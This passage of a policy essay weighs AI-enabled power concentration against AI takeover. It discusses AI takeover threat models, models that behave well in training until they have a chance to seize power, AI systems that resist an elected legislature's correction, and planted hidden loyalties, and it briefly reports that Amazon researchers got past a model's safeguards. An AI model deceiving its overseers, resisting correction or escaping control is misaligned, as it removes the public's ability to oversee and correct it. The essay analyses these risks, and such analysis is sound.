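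The proposal has a difficulty that Friederich does not fully resolve. An AI system that resisted every would-be dictator might also resist an elected legislature that wanted to change it. Friederich expects such systems to develop preferences that nobody chose, perhaps about how people should organise markets or whether they should live in big cities. A government that had to accommodate those preferences would give up some democratic control, which the constraint form forbids.

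Whoever trains the systems could also give them his own preferences instead. Dickens raises this problem about any AI designed to protect democracy. He suggests laws that would make training public and open to audit, but says it is not obvious how they would work or who would enforce them. Friederich acknowledges that rushing to build symbiotic AI ahead of the autocracies could itself cause catastrophic misalignment. He has since written that AGI development may have to slow down radically.

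It would be safer to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, while leaving lawful institutions able to correct it in every other respect. This would lose part of Friederich's protection, because a ruler who captured those institutions could use them to retrain the AI. But it would avoid giving permanent authority to systems whose preferences nobody can predict.

### Do other safety measures depend on democratic institutions?

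The next premise is that other safety measures depend on institutions that can adopt, enforce and correct them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI can damage such institutions even if every model behaves well. They describe government as a loop in which citizens give officials demands and information, officials turn these into decisions, and citizens learn of the decisions and respond. AI could weaken the connection between any two stages.

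Suppose an agency that regulates AI asks for public comments, and has 20 employees who can each read 50 a day. A million polite, relevant submissions written with AI would take them 1,000 working days, or about four years. Checking that every sender was a real citizen would not solve the problem, because if everyone used AI to write, officials could no longer tell from how carefully or skillfully a letter was written how much its author knew or cared about the subject.

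A ministry that buys a frontier model also gets the developer's rules about what the model should and should not do, which voters did not choose. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that making models safe works only if functioning institutions decide what "safe" means and hold developers accountable.

Critics can reply that democracies act slowly and often choose badly. A legislature may take two years to pass a law about models that developers replace every few months, and voters may prefer candidates who oppose any regulation. A dictator could impose a safety rule overnight. Some people have suggested that an authoritarian United States might get on better with China, which would remove one reason for the two countries to race.

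But deciding quickly helps only if the decision is right, and dictatorships are bad at discovering their mistakes, as China's zero-covid policy suggests. They also do not reliably cooperate with each other. For example, Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their shared border in 1969.

Arms control gives mixed evidence about whether safety agreements need democracies. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It had no free press or independent courts to expose the programme, and Western governments learned its full scale only after scientists defected. But the Soviet Union destroyed its medium-range missiles under a 1987 treaty that let American inspectors visit its bases. Autocracies can therefore keep safety agreements when outsiders can check compliance. However, it is harder for outsiders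 to discover what someone is training an AI system to do than to count missiles or data centres.

The premise is strongest for rules inside a country, where a government that has escaped its courts can exempt its own AI projects from any safety law. It still leaves room to change today's institutions, and Lazar and Pascal think constitutional democracy itself may need rethinking to keep control. They expect problems to arise faster than people can deal with them, which would tempt governments to let AI set priorities as well as carry out decisions. They also think decades of experience with automation suggest that people who are supposed to supervise machines at critical moments usually fail.

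### What people would lose, and for how long

The case for urgency rests on the premise that losing democratic institutions may be irreversible, because AI could block the ways people have removed dictators. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it. If so, protecting democracy would require more than stopping people who plot to seize power.

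Apart from oil states and a few exceptions such as Singapore, rich countries have rarely stayed autocratic for long. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. On this record, the United States would probably keep its democracy or soon recover it. But those countries grew rich through their people's work, and a country that grew rich through AI might be more like the oil states.

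Irreversibility is a good reason to worry more about a permanent dictatorship than about a bad president. It is a weaker reason to rank dictatorship above AI takeover or human extinction, because a takeover would be permanent too, and extinction certainly would be.

Dickens questions whether democracy is the right thing to protect. He considers the ability to vote much less important than property rights and individual freedom, and agrees with the writer Andy Masley that a single AI governed by majority vote could force everyone to do what most people want. He also would not want to make liberal democracy permanent, because people may one day find something better.

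Part of this disagreement is about words, since democratic institutions in the broad sense include civil liberties and the courts that protect them. The rest is about whether rights would be safe without votes. Hong Kong had independent courts, a lively press and secure property for decades, although its people never chose their own government. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law. Within about two years the authorities had jailed leading opposition politicians and forced the largest pro-democracy newspaper to close, and residents could not vote out the people responsible.

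Votes without rights leave minorities no safer than rights without votes, so it makes little sense to defend one without the other. Neither protects those who can't vote or claim rights. Dickens points out that most sentient beings are animals, and that liberal societies have done little for the ones on factory farms. These societies could also neglect digital minds, if AI systems turn out to have experiences that matter morally. Protecting democracy would at least leave people free to reconsider how they treat animals and digital minds.

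### Can donors and researchers protect American democracy?

The argument also assumes that work done now can make a difference. In 2025, people in effective altruism argued over whether to put money and staff into defending American democracy. Supporters said the movement had already changed the way many donors choose global health charities, and could do the same for groups that protect elections. They thought donors neglected underlying causes such as campaign finance, partisan primaries and the electoral system.

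Supporters also cited research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that 53 percent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. Most of these campaigns aimed to remove dictators or foreign occupiers, so the finding is only indirect evidence about protecting a democracy that still holds elections. Nonviolent campaigns have also succeeded less often since about 2010.

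Sceptics replied that the field was already crowded. Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign lost despite raising more than $1 billion, and another $10 million would have increased its budget by less than 1 percent. Well-funded legal organisations were already challenging the new administration in court. Some sceptics also doubted that a movement full of scientists and engineers had much political talent.

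They also worried about partisanship. AI safety organisations need to work with whoever is in office, and a group that had campaigned against the president would find it harder to advise his officials on AI. A few participants thought the threat was exaggerated and expected Trump to respect court orders and elections.

V-Dem's scores for 2025 weaken the last of these objections, but they don't show that donors could have prevented the decline. Most of the decline came from Congress deferring to the president, and the Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterms may do more to change that than any charity could have. The sceptics are probably right that AI safety specialists have little to add to the general defence of American democracy, but this doesn't apply to people who already have political skills and connections.

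### Work on AI's part in the problem

Far fewer people work specifically on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* names only three organisations that do most of this work: Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

This work is also less partisan, because each party has reason to fear what the other could do with AI. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said this work can draw on centuries of thinking about checks and balances. She was enthusiastic about giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, and about building AI tools that help people make sense of events. The 80,000 Hours profile says almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including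 most powerful people, who could lose everything to a rival.

Hardly anyone has yet tested whether any of this works. The people who would gain from concentrated power can often remove the safeguards against it. The profile recommends that most people keep the risk in mind for now without working on it directly, partly because badly planned efforts could make it worse.

Publicising the danger could make matters worse if it worked so effectively that people rushed to seize power before their rivals did. Suppose two officials each value shared power at 10. An official who seizes power alone gets 8, because ruling alone is risky. If both try, each gets 4, and an official who holds back while the other seizes power gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the other will try, holding back is worth 10(1 − *q*) and trying is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q*. Trying is therefore worth more when *q* is above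 one third.

Both officials would prefer to keep sharing power. But if alarming reports raised each one's estimate of *q* from 20 percent to 40 percent, both would try to seize power. Publicity could also give the idea of a coup to someone who had never considered one.

Secrecy is risky too, because legislators can't guard against a danger they have never heard of. It is better to choose carefully what to publicise. In the example, announcing that auditors now check military AI for hidden loyalties would lower *q*, since each official would know that the other had less chance of succeeding. The 80,000 Hours profile similarly favours transparency measures and audits over detailed descriptions of how to carry out a coup, and suggests less adversarial language. It also warns that some safeguards take power from one actor only to give it to another. For example, government oversight of AI companies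 can make it easier for officials to seize power.

### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

How much priority democracy deserves depends partly on how bad a takeover by a few people would be compared with one by AI systems. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson, co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, tentatively disagreed with many AI safety researchers' assumption that rule by humans would be better.

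He begins by comparing the typical human with the typical AI system. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI for being helpful and honest. Developers can also monitor AI far more closely than parents or police can monitor a person. He therefore expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than most humans do.

But the comparison has to be between the humans and AI systems that would seize power. Davidson notes that people know much less about the values of future AI systems than about those of other people, so the worst AI systems might be far worse than the average one. Suppose values on a moral scale follow a bell curve for both groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for AI systems. If only those who score below −2 seize power, the humans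 who do so will average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −2.9, even though the typical AI system is better than the typical human.

Davidson argues that this picture is too simple. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect laws and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would prove that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that its other values were bad. Humans who seize power are likely to be unusually ruthless and may be sadistic or vengeful. He thinks these traits are less likely in AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though the ruler could avoid such mistakes by taking advice from AI.

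He also gives reasons for doubt. A secure dictator might be kinder, and developers seemed likely to train future systems mostly on automated tasks such as programming, which reward completing the work and involve little training in kindness. A system with such drives might use the world's resources for something of almost no value to humans.

The most serious reply in the online discussion of the note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* concerned extinction. One reader argued that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, and that life might improve again as long as some humans survived. Another reader answered that past tyrants spared people partly because they needed them, and that a ruler with AI servants, soldiers and companions would not need them.

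Other readers doubted that good behaviour in training is evidence of good values. A system clever enough to take over would behave well until it had the chance, whatever its values. Training can also teach something that nobody intended. One network trained to identify tumours in photographs learned instead to identify the rulers beside them. Developers noticed that mistake, but they might not understand what a far more complex system had learned.

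The disagreement depends largely on how difficult alignment is. If it is fairly easy, an AI that took over would probably have learned many decent values, and Davidson could be right. But if it is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything, and most goals would leave no place for humans. Davidson's case has weakened since 2025, because developers now rely much more on the automated training that worried him. The possibility of extinction is a good reason to consider AI takeover worse on average, but nobody has evidence precise enough to say by how much.

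### Comparing the expected losses

The last premise is that protecting democracy would do more good than other safety work. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Let the loss from an AI takeover be 1, and suppose it has a 10 percent chance of happening. In the remaining 90 percent of cases, use nonplus's estimate of a 23 percent chance of extreme power concentration, and suppose that this would be half as bad. The expected losses are

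AI takeover: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

Power concentration: 0.90 × 0.23 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10.

The 10 percent and the 0.5 are only illustrations. The calculation also extends nonplus's assumptions about superintelligence and alignment to every case without an AI takeover.

The result is sensitive to how bad concentrated power would be.

| Loss from power concentration (AI takeover = 1) | Expected loss from power concentration | Expected loss from AI takeover |
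|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Someone who expects most dictators to share their wealth and leave people alone might choose 0.1, while someone who agrees with Davidson would choose a figure above 1. *New 80k problem profile* mentions a complaint that the difference between human and AI takeover hardly matters because either would destroy most of the future's value. People who make this complaint should choose a figure close to 1, which makes power concentration the larger of the two risks in the example.

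Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among those who shape the future. Groups with different values can trade. If one cares most about wilderness on Earth and another about settling other planets, each can get most of what it wants, whereas a single ruler need not give either of them anything. But Dickens warns that many superintelligent systems with different goals might fight wars, or threaten to torture people to get their way. A ruler who prevented this would do some good, which is one reason to keep the figure below 1.

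Even if AI takeover and power concentration had equal expected losses, work on the two would not be equally valuable. Cutting the chance of AI takeover by one percentage point gains slightly less than 0.01, because a dictator could still take power in a world that avoids takeover. The expected loss from power concentration in that world is 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.115, so the gain is 0.01 × (1 − 0.115) ≈ 0.009. Cutting the 23 percent chance of power concentration by one point gains 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0045, where 0.9 is the chance that AI takeover doesn't happen and 0.5 is the loss if power is concentrated. A one-point cut in the chance of AI takeover is therefore worth about twice as much as a one-point cut in the chance of power concentration.

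The ranking then depends on how many points each additional person could remove. Suppose that every doubling of the workforce cuts a risk by a tenth, and that 1,000 people work on AI takeover and 50 on power concentration. Fifty more people would double the workforce on power concentration, for a gain of about 0.010, but would increase the workforce on AI takeover by only 5 percent, for a gain of about 0.0006. Working on concentration would then be roughly 17 times as valuable.

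But if everyone who defends courts, elections and a free press were already working on the same problem, the smaller field might really have 50,000 people in it. Fifty more would gain only about 0.000015, roughly a fortieth of what they would gain by working on AI takeover. The case for giving democracy more attention is therefore much stronger for specialised work on AI than for democracy in general. It also weakens as the specialised field grows, so even a strong case for hiring the next 50 people would not justify pausing all other safety work.

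Some work reduces both risks. An auditor who inspects a model's training for signs of tampering may find a loyalty an executive planted or a goal the system developed by itself. If audits cut each risk in the example by a tenth, they would gain about 0.019 in total, and the auditor would not need to know which risk was greater.

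## Safety measures that themselves concentrate power

Some other safety measures reduce the danger from AI systems by giving a few people more power, which could make a takeover by those people easier. A government that can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model can also use that power against a company that has criticised it. The constraint form of the democracy-first claim addresses this conflict by ruling out safety measures that put power beyond democratic correction. Applying it means asking who gains power from each measure and whether anyone could take that power away.

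| Measure | Danger it reduces | Who gains power | What could offset this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of frontier models | Release of models that are misaligned or help people cause mass harm | The licensing body and established companies | A law with published standards, deadlines and appeals to a court |
| A single national or international project | Rival developers neglecting safety to win a race | Whoever runs the project | Several governments that must all agree, under a treaty that expires |
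| Monitoring of computing capacity | Secret training of dangerous models | Whoever sees the data or can switch off the machines | Limits to very large users, with no exemption for governments |
| Restricted release | Criminals and hostile states getting dangerous abilities | The first users and whoever selects them | Neutral criteria and short time limits |
| A race by democracies to a decisive lead | World domination by an autocracy | The leading government and its AI suppliers | Joint command by several democracies |

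### The case for restricting access

Nick Bostrom made the best-known general argument for such measures in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day humanity might draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to make nuclear bombs from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 attackers, and police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight.

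Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology could survive only if it could stop individuals before they used it and keep states from using it against one another. He doesn't claim that a black ball exists, and he acknowledges that mass surveillance and global government could also serve a tyrant. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) similarly worries that deeper scientific understanding keeps giving people more power to damage the world.

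An AI system that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would resemble Bostrom's easy bomb. This worry is greatest for open-weight models, because developers can't recall downloaded copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

### The case against

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thinks restricting access to AI models could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that a general-purpose model, like a pen or a computer, can always be used for harm, so regulators can prevent misuse only by keeping the public away from the model itself. People would get a narrow service instead, as they did when OpenAI put GPT-4 behind ChatGPT. The company's own staff still have the full model, and they can study it, modify it and use it to build the next one.

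Everyone who wants power would then try to steal such a model, or to work at a company that has one or at the agency that licenses them. Howard warns that a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He would regulate risky uses of AI, such as those in medicine, and require people to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. He would also support open models, because he expects most people to use them to create and protect.

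Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which thousands of companies could have afforded. Anthropic now spends nearly a hundred times as much on computing every quarter. Power over frontier AI has therefore become concentrated without a licensing law, and rejecting such a law would not by itself give the public full access to the best models. But requiring licences could make it even harder for new companies to catch up.

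Howard and Bostrom both think AI could become enormously powerful, but they disagree about whether exclusive control by a few people would be harder to survive than access for billions of users, a few of them malicious. The answer probably differs between fields. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days, so giving defenders a powerful hacking model may do more good than harm. The case for restricting access is much stronger in biology, because a new virus could kill many people before anyone made a vaccine.

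Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that AI will soon be so powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They contrast non-proliferation, which limits who can have powerful models, with resilience, which helps society withstand misuse. They argue that non-proliferation is hard to enforce, concentrates power, and makes everyone depend on a few developers' safeguards. For example, a model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but email filters can still catch the fraud.

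Resilience gives nobody new power over anyone else. But it takes time to build, and a model could learn to do something very dangerous before society has prepared for it. Howard and Narayanan are also not fully independent critics. With the philosopher Seth Lazar, they had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

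### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and the United States had to decide what to do about it. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

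The order stated that nothing in this part of it authorised a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order was a good basis for regulation but should have been mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

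### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

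At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought it probably relied on export control law, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It was unclear whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover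 it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the order unprecedented.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method that revealed minor, already known flaws. It later tested eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government gave outsiders no evidence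 against it.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff, and computing capacity for joint research. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed cooperation among the conditions for lifting the controls. Fable returned on 1 July.

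Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 government-approved companies. It had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the government gave its approval. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune (2026).

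### Licensing or ordinary oversight?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government, he writes, now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. Formally, OpenAI agreed to a request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The free-market R Street Institute similarly described the order to Anthropic as the mandatory preclearance that the president had disclaimed ten days earlier.

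Conner imagines two ways to abuse this power. Before an election, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuse the Democrats. A president could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, or that another administration might have done the same.

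This could reasonably be seen as ordinary oversight. The government acted on a specific technical report from a company that had invested heavily in Anthropic, and reversed its decision within three weeks. GPT-5.6 reached the public only 13 days after its limited release. Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Its chief executive had called for such a power shortly before the order, though he also wanted protection against political favouritism.

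But a regulator normally publishes its standards and gives reasons that a court can examine. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. The government was also still fighting Anthropic over the supply chain designation, and Hegseth publicly welcomed the company's new trouble. The Council on Foreign Relations recorded two competing explanations: the order continued this dispute, or Anthropic had shared a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

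The restrictions on GPT-5.6 weaken the claim that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, while it sent Anthropic an order that disrupted a product already in use. Unless the government gives its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it treated the companies differently because their models posed different risks or because it favoured OpenAI.

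The episode therefore supports the worry about licensing, though it doesn't show that anyone abused the power for political ends. For several weeks, the most advanced American models could not be released without officials' approval, under rules the public could not read. If those officials had been acting on a grudge or helping a friend, the public record might have looked much the same. By contrast, judges could examine the supply chain designation because Hegseth had invoked specific laws.

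The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

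### What a licensing law would need

Congress could replace this improvised system with a law. Conner proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that he discloses the decision, courts can review it and Congress can override it. Suppose an official could block a model for 30 days on his own authority but needed a judge's approval to continue. He could still respond to an emergency, and a company he blocked out of spite would wait only a month for a hearing.

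Such a law would need to guard against later governments as well as the present one. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Howard's worry about established companies also applies. Anthropic wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers, but large companies can more easily afford testing and lawyers than new ones.

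Licensing would do little about dangerous abilities already available in open models. The administration's framework leaves these models out, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A law that covered them would face constitutional limits. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing system for model weights should protect free speech, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. These limits make licensing harder to abuse, but they also leave open models as the gap that most worries people who fear a black ball.

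### Who gets a dangerous model first

A company can restrict access to a model without government involvement. Anthropic decided by itself that Mythos was too dangerous for the public and chose which organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. This also helps build the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because defenders can prepare before attackers get similar tools. But a bank or software company that Anthropic left out would have to wait, and would have no power to vote out the managers who made that decision.

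The government took over part of this choice for GPT-5.6. That made the choice more accountable to voters in principle, but they had no published criteria for judging it. The Congressional Research Service also warned that hostile actors might try to steal the sensitive details about models and cyber threats that the government would now hold.

The power that a restricted release gives to those with early access depends largely on how long the restriction lasts. A two-week head start for 20 companies is unlikely to change who governs a country, but it could if AI research sped up enough. Any time limit should therefore shorten as progress accelerates, or depend on the size of the gap in ability between those with access and those without.

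### Watching the machines

A government can't license a model it doesn't know about, so many licensing proposals also involve monitoring computing capacity. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing capacity is convenient to regulate because large data centres are easy to detect, chips are countable, and a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. They also warned that badly designed rules could threaten privacy and centralise power.

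In 2023 the Biden administration told developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 of them would reach this threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

A gaming computer a tenth as fast would need about 32,000 years, so the rule could cover every very large project without applying to ordinary people.

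Howard objects that people could link their computers over the internet. A million gaming computers would reach the threshold in the same 12 days if they could work together perfectly. He concludes that governments would eventually have to watch every personal computer, and cites Yonadav Shavit, who proposed monitoring AI chips but considered such surveillance of individuals unacceptable. The objection is serious in the long run, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If the requirement fell threefold each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. For now, a million scattered computers would take much longer than 12 days, because home internet connections are far slower than those inside a data centre.

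Monitoring could also protect democracy. Several routes to an AI-enabled coup depend on someone training powerful systems in secret, and an unexplained rise in a company's or ministry's computing use would give a legislature early warning. For this to work, monitoring would have to cover the government's own projects, and someone outside the executive would have to be able to see the reports.

A remote off switch for data centres would give officials much more power than reporting does. It could stop an AI system that had escaped control, but a president could also use it against a newspaper's or an opposition party's servers. It would be safer to require two separately appointed officials to agree before anyone used the switch, and a court to review each use soon afterwards.

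### One project

Merging frontier developers into a single project would end the race between them and make it easier to guard their models. But it would remove the rivals who could expose or resist a leader's plan to seize power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that if an intelligence explosion were large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The project's systems would obey its governing board by default and might soon be able to build an army and disarm every other country.

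The essay favours a government project over a private one in that scenario, because companies did not develop their rules to govern political power. An AGI aligned to a chief executive could make that person a dictator, and even one aligned to the company would mainly serve its largest shareholders. The essay prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government, because the other members could oppose one that became authoritarian.

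Suppose each government has a 10 percent chance of becoming authoritarian while the project lasts. If one government runs it, the risk of authoritarian control is 10 percent. If three share it and decide by majority, the risk falls to 2.8 percent. If all three must agree, it falls to 0.1 percent. These figures assume that each government's risk is independent of the others', but democracies have often weakened together. Requiring all three to agree would also let one government block an urgent safety measure.

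Forethought's essay proposes fixed but unequal voting weights for the countries in the coalition. Equal votes would give around 100 small countries each at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Votes that changed with population would let a member gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The proposal would also leave out autocracies, partly because in a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join.

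The arrangement would also be temporary, like the first agreement on the satellite consortium Intelsat, so that members could design something better with AGI's help. It is doubtful whether a treaty's expiry date could restrain a project that had become stronger than all the governments that signed it. The essay claims only that these features become more attractive if a world government is a real possibility, not that such a project is desirable overall.

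### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei proposed that democracies form an "entente" to stay ahead in AI. They would secure their supply of chips, build quickly and deny advanced chips to their adversaries. They would use their lead to gain military superiority, while offering AI's benefits to countries that supported the spread of democracy. Eventually, even their worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world where democracies permanently have the upper hand.

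The proposal addresses a real danger, since an autocracy with a decisive lead might never give it up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) classifies it under the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. That belief assumes the winners can control what they build. The physicist Max Tegmark disputed this assumption in a 2024 essay that called the entente a delusion. He argued that developers were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a race would probably end with neither side in charge.

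*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, adds that the reasons for racing are also reasons for a rival to attack. Suppose a rival values its independence at 100 and expects to lose everything if the democracies win and break their promise to leave it alone. If sabotaging the democracies' data centres now would leave it with 30, it should wait only if it thinks they are more than 30 percent likely to keep their promise. Forethought recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances. But export controls and a drive for military superiority make such assurances harder to believe.

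Amadori and colleagues also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who lists the assumptions behind the race. One is that AI can speed up AI research, for which there is now good evidence. Another is that a leader could keep its advantage indefinitely, which nobody has shown. If it couldn't, the democracies would have given up time for safety in exchange for a temporary lead.

The entente strategy also depends on its members remaining democracies. A decisive lead could last far longer than any government's term, and the American score for liberal democracy fell by almost a quarter in 2025. If several democracies shared command, one member's decline would matter less. But most of the people over whom the entente had military superiority would still have no vote in any member country.

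### Which measures pass the test

A race to a decisive lead conflicts with democratic control even if democracies win it, because the goal is to become too powerful for anyone else to resist. A single national project also conflicts with democratic control, at least once the project's AI systems are stronger than the rest of the state. A constitution can make the project's leaders legally accountable, but officials would have no comparable AI to enforce it with. Someone who accepts the constraint form should reject both the race and the project, unless the only alternative is an AI takeover or domination by an autocracy, either of which would end democratic control anyway.

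Requiring developers to report very large training runs serves both safety and democracy, provided that governments must report their own. The reports help officials find dangerous projects and legislators find secret ones, without giving anyone a more capable AI system. The requirement would no longer serve both aims if officials extended it to personal computers.

Licensing, restricted release and an international project could each concentrate power or avoid doing so, depending on their design. A licensing agency that can only refuse licenses, and must defend each refusal in court, has much less power than one that also chooses who may use a model before the public can. Under the American arrangement of 2026, officials published no reasons for a refusal and also approved the first users. Congress could change both practices while keeping the power to stop a dangerous release. An international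 project would be harder to correct once it had succeeded, so its members would have to agree on how to divide control before building anything that could override their decisions.

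## Rules and safeguards meant to keep AI under democratic control

Dividing control over an AI project in advance is one of many proposed safeguards against misuse of AI by the people in charge. Others apply to the AI systems themselves, the companies that build them, or the governments that use them. Davidson and colleagues give the most detailed list at the end of their study of AI-enabled coups. They want these safeguards in place before AI can give plotters meaningful help, and they admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them.

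In one scenario, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch and demands that they put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether an order is legal. The press objects and officials resign, but he replaces people with loyal AI systems, and the courts let him continue. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar pointed out that the AI systems might have no good way to report wrongdoing.

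The test is harder if he has just won an election by a wide margin, his party controls the legislature, and he orders each safeguard removed on the grounds that it obstructs what people voted for. A safeguard is most likely to survive if he needs help to remove it from someone he can't dismiss, and least likely if he can simply stop enforcing it.

### AI that follows the law

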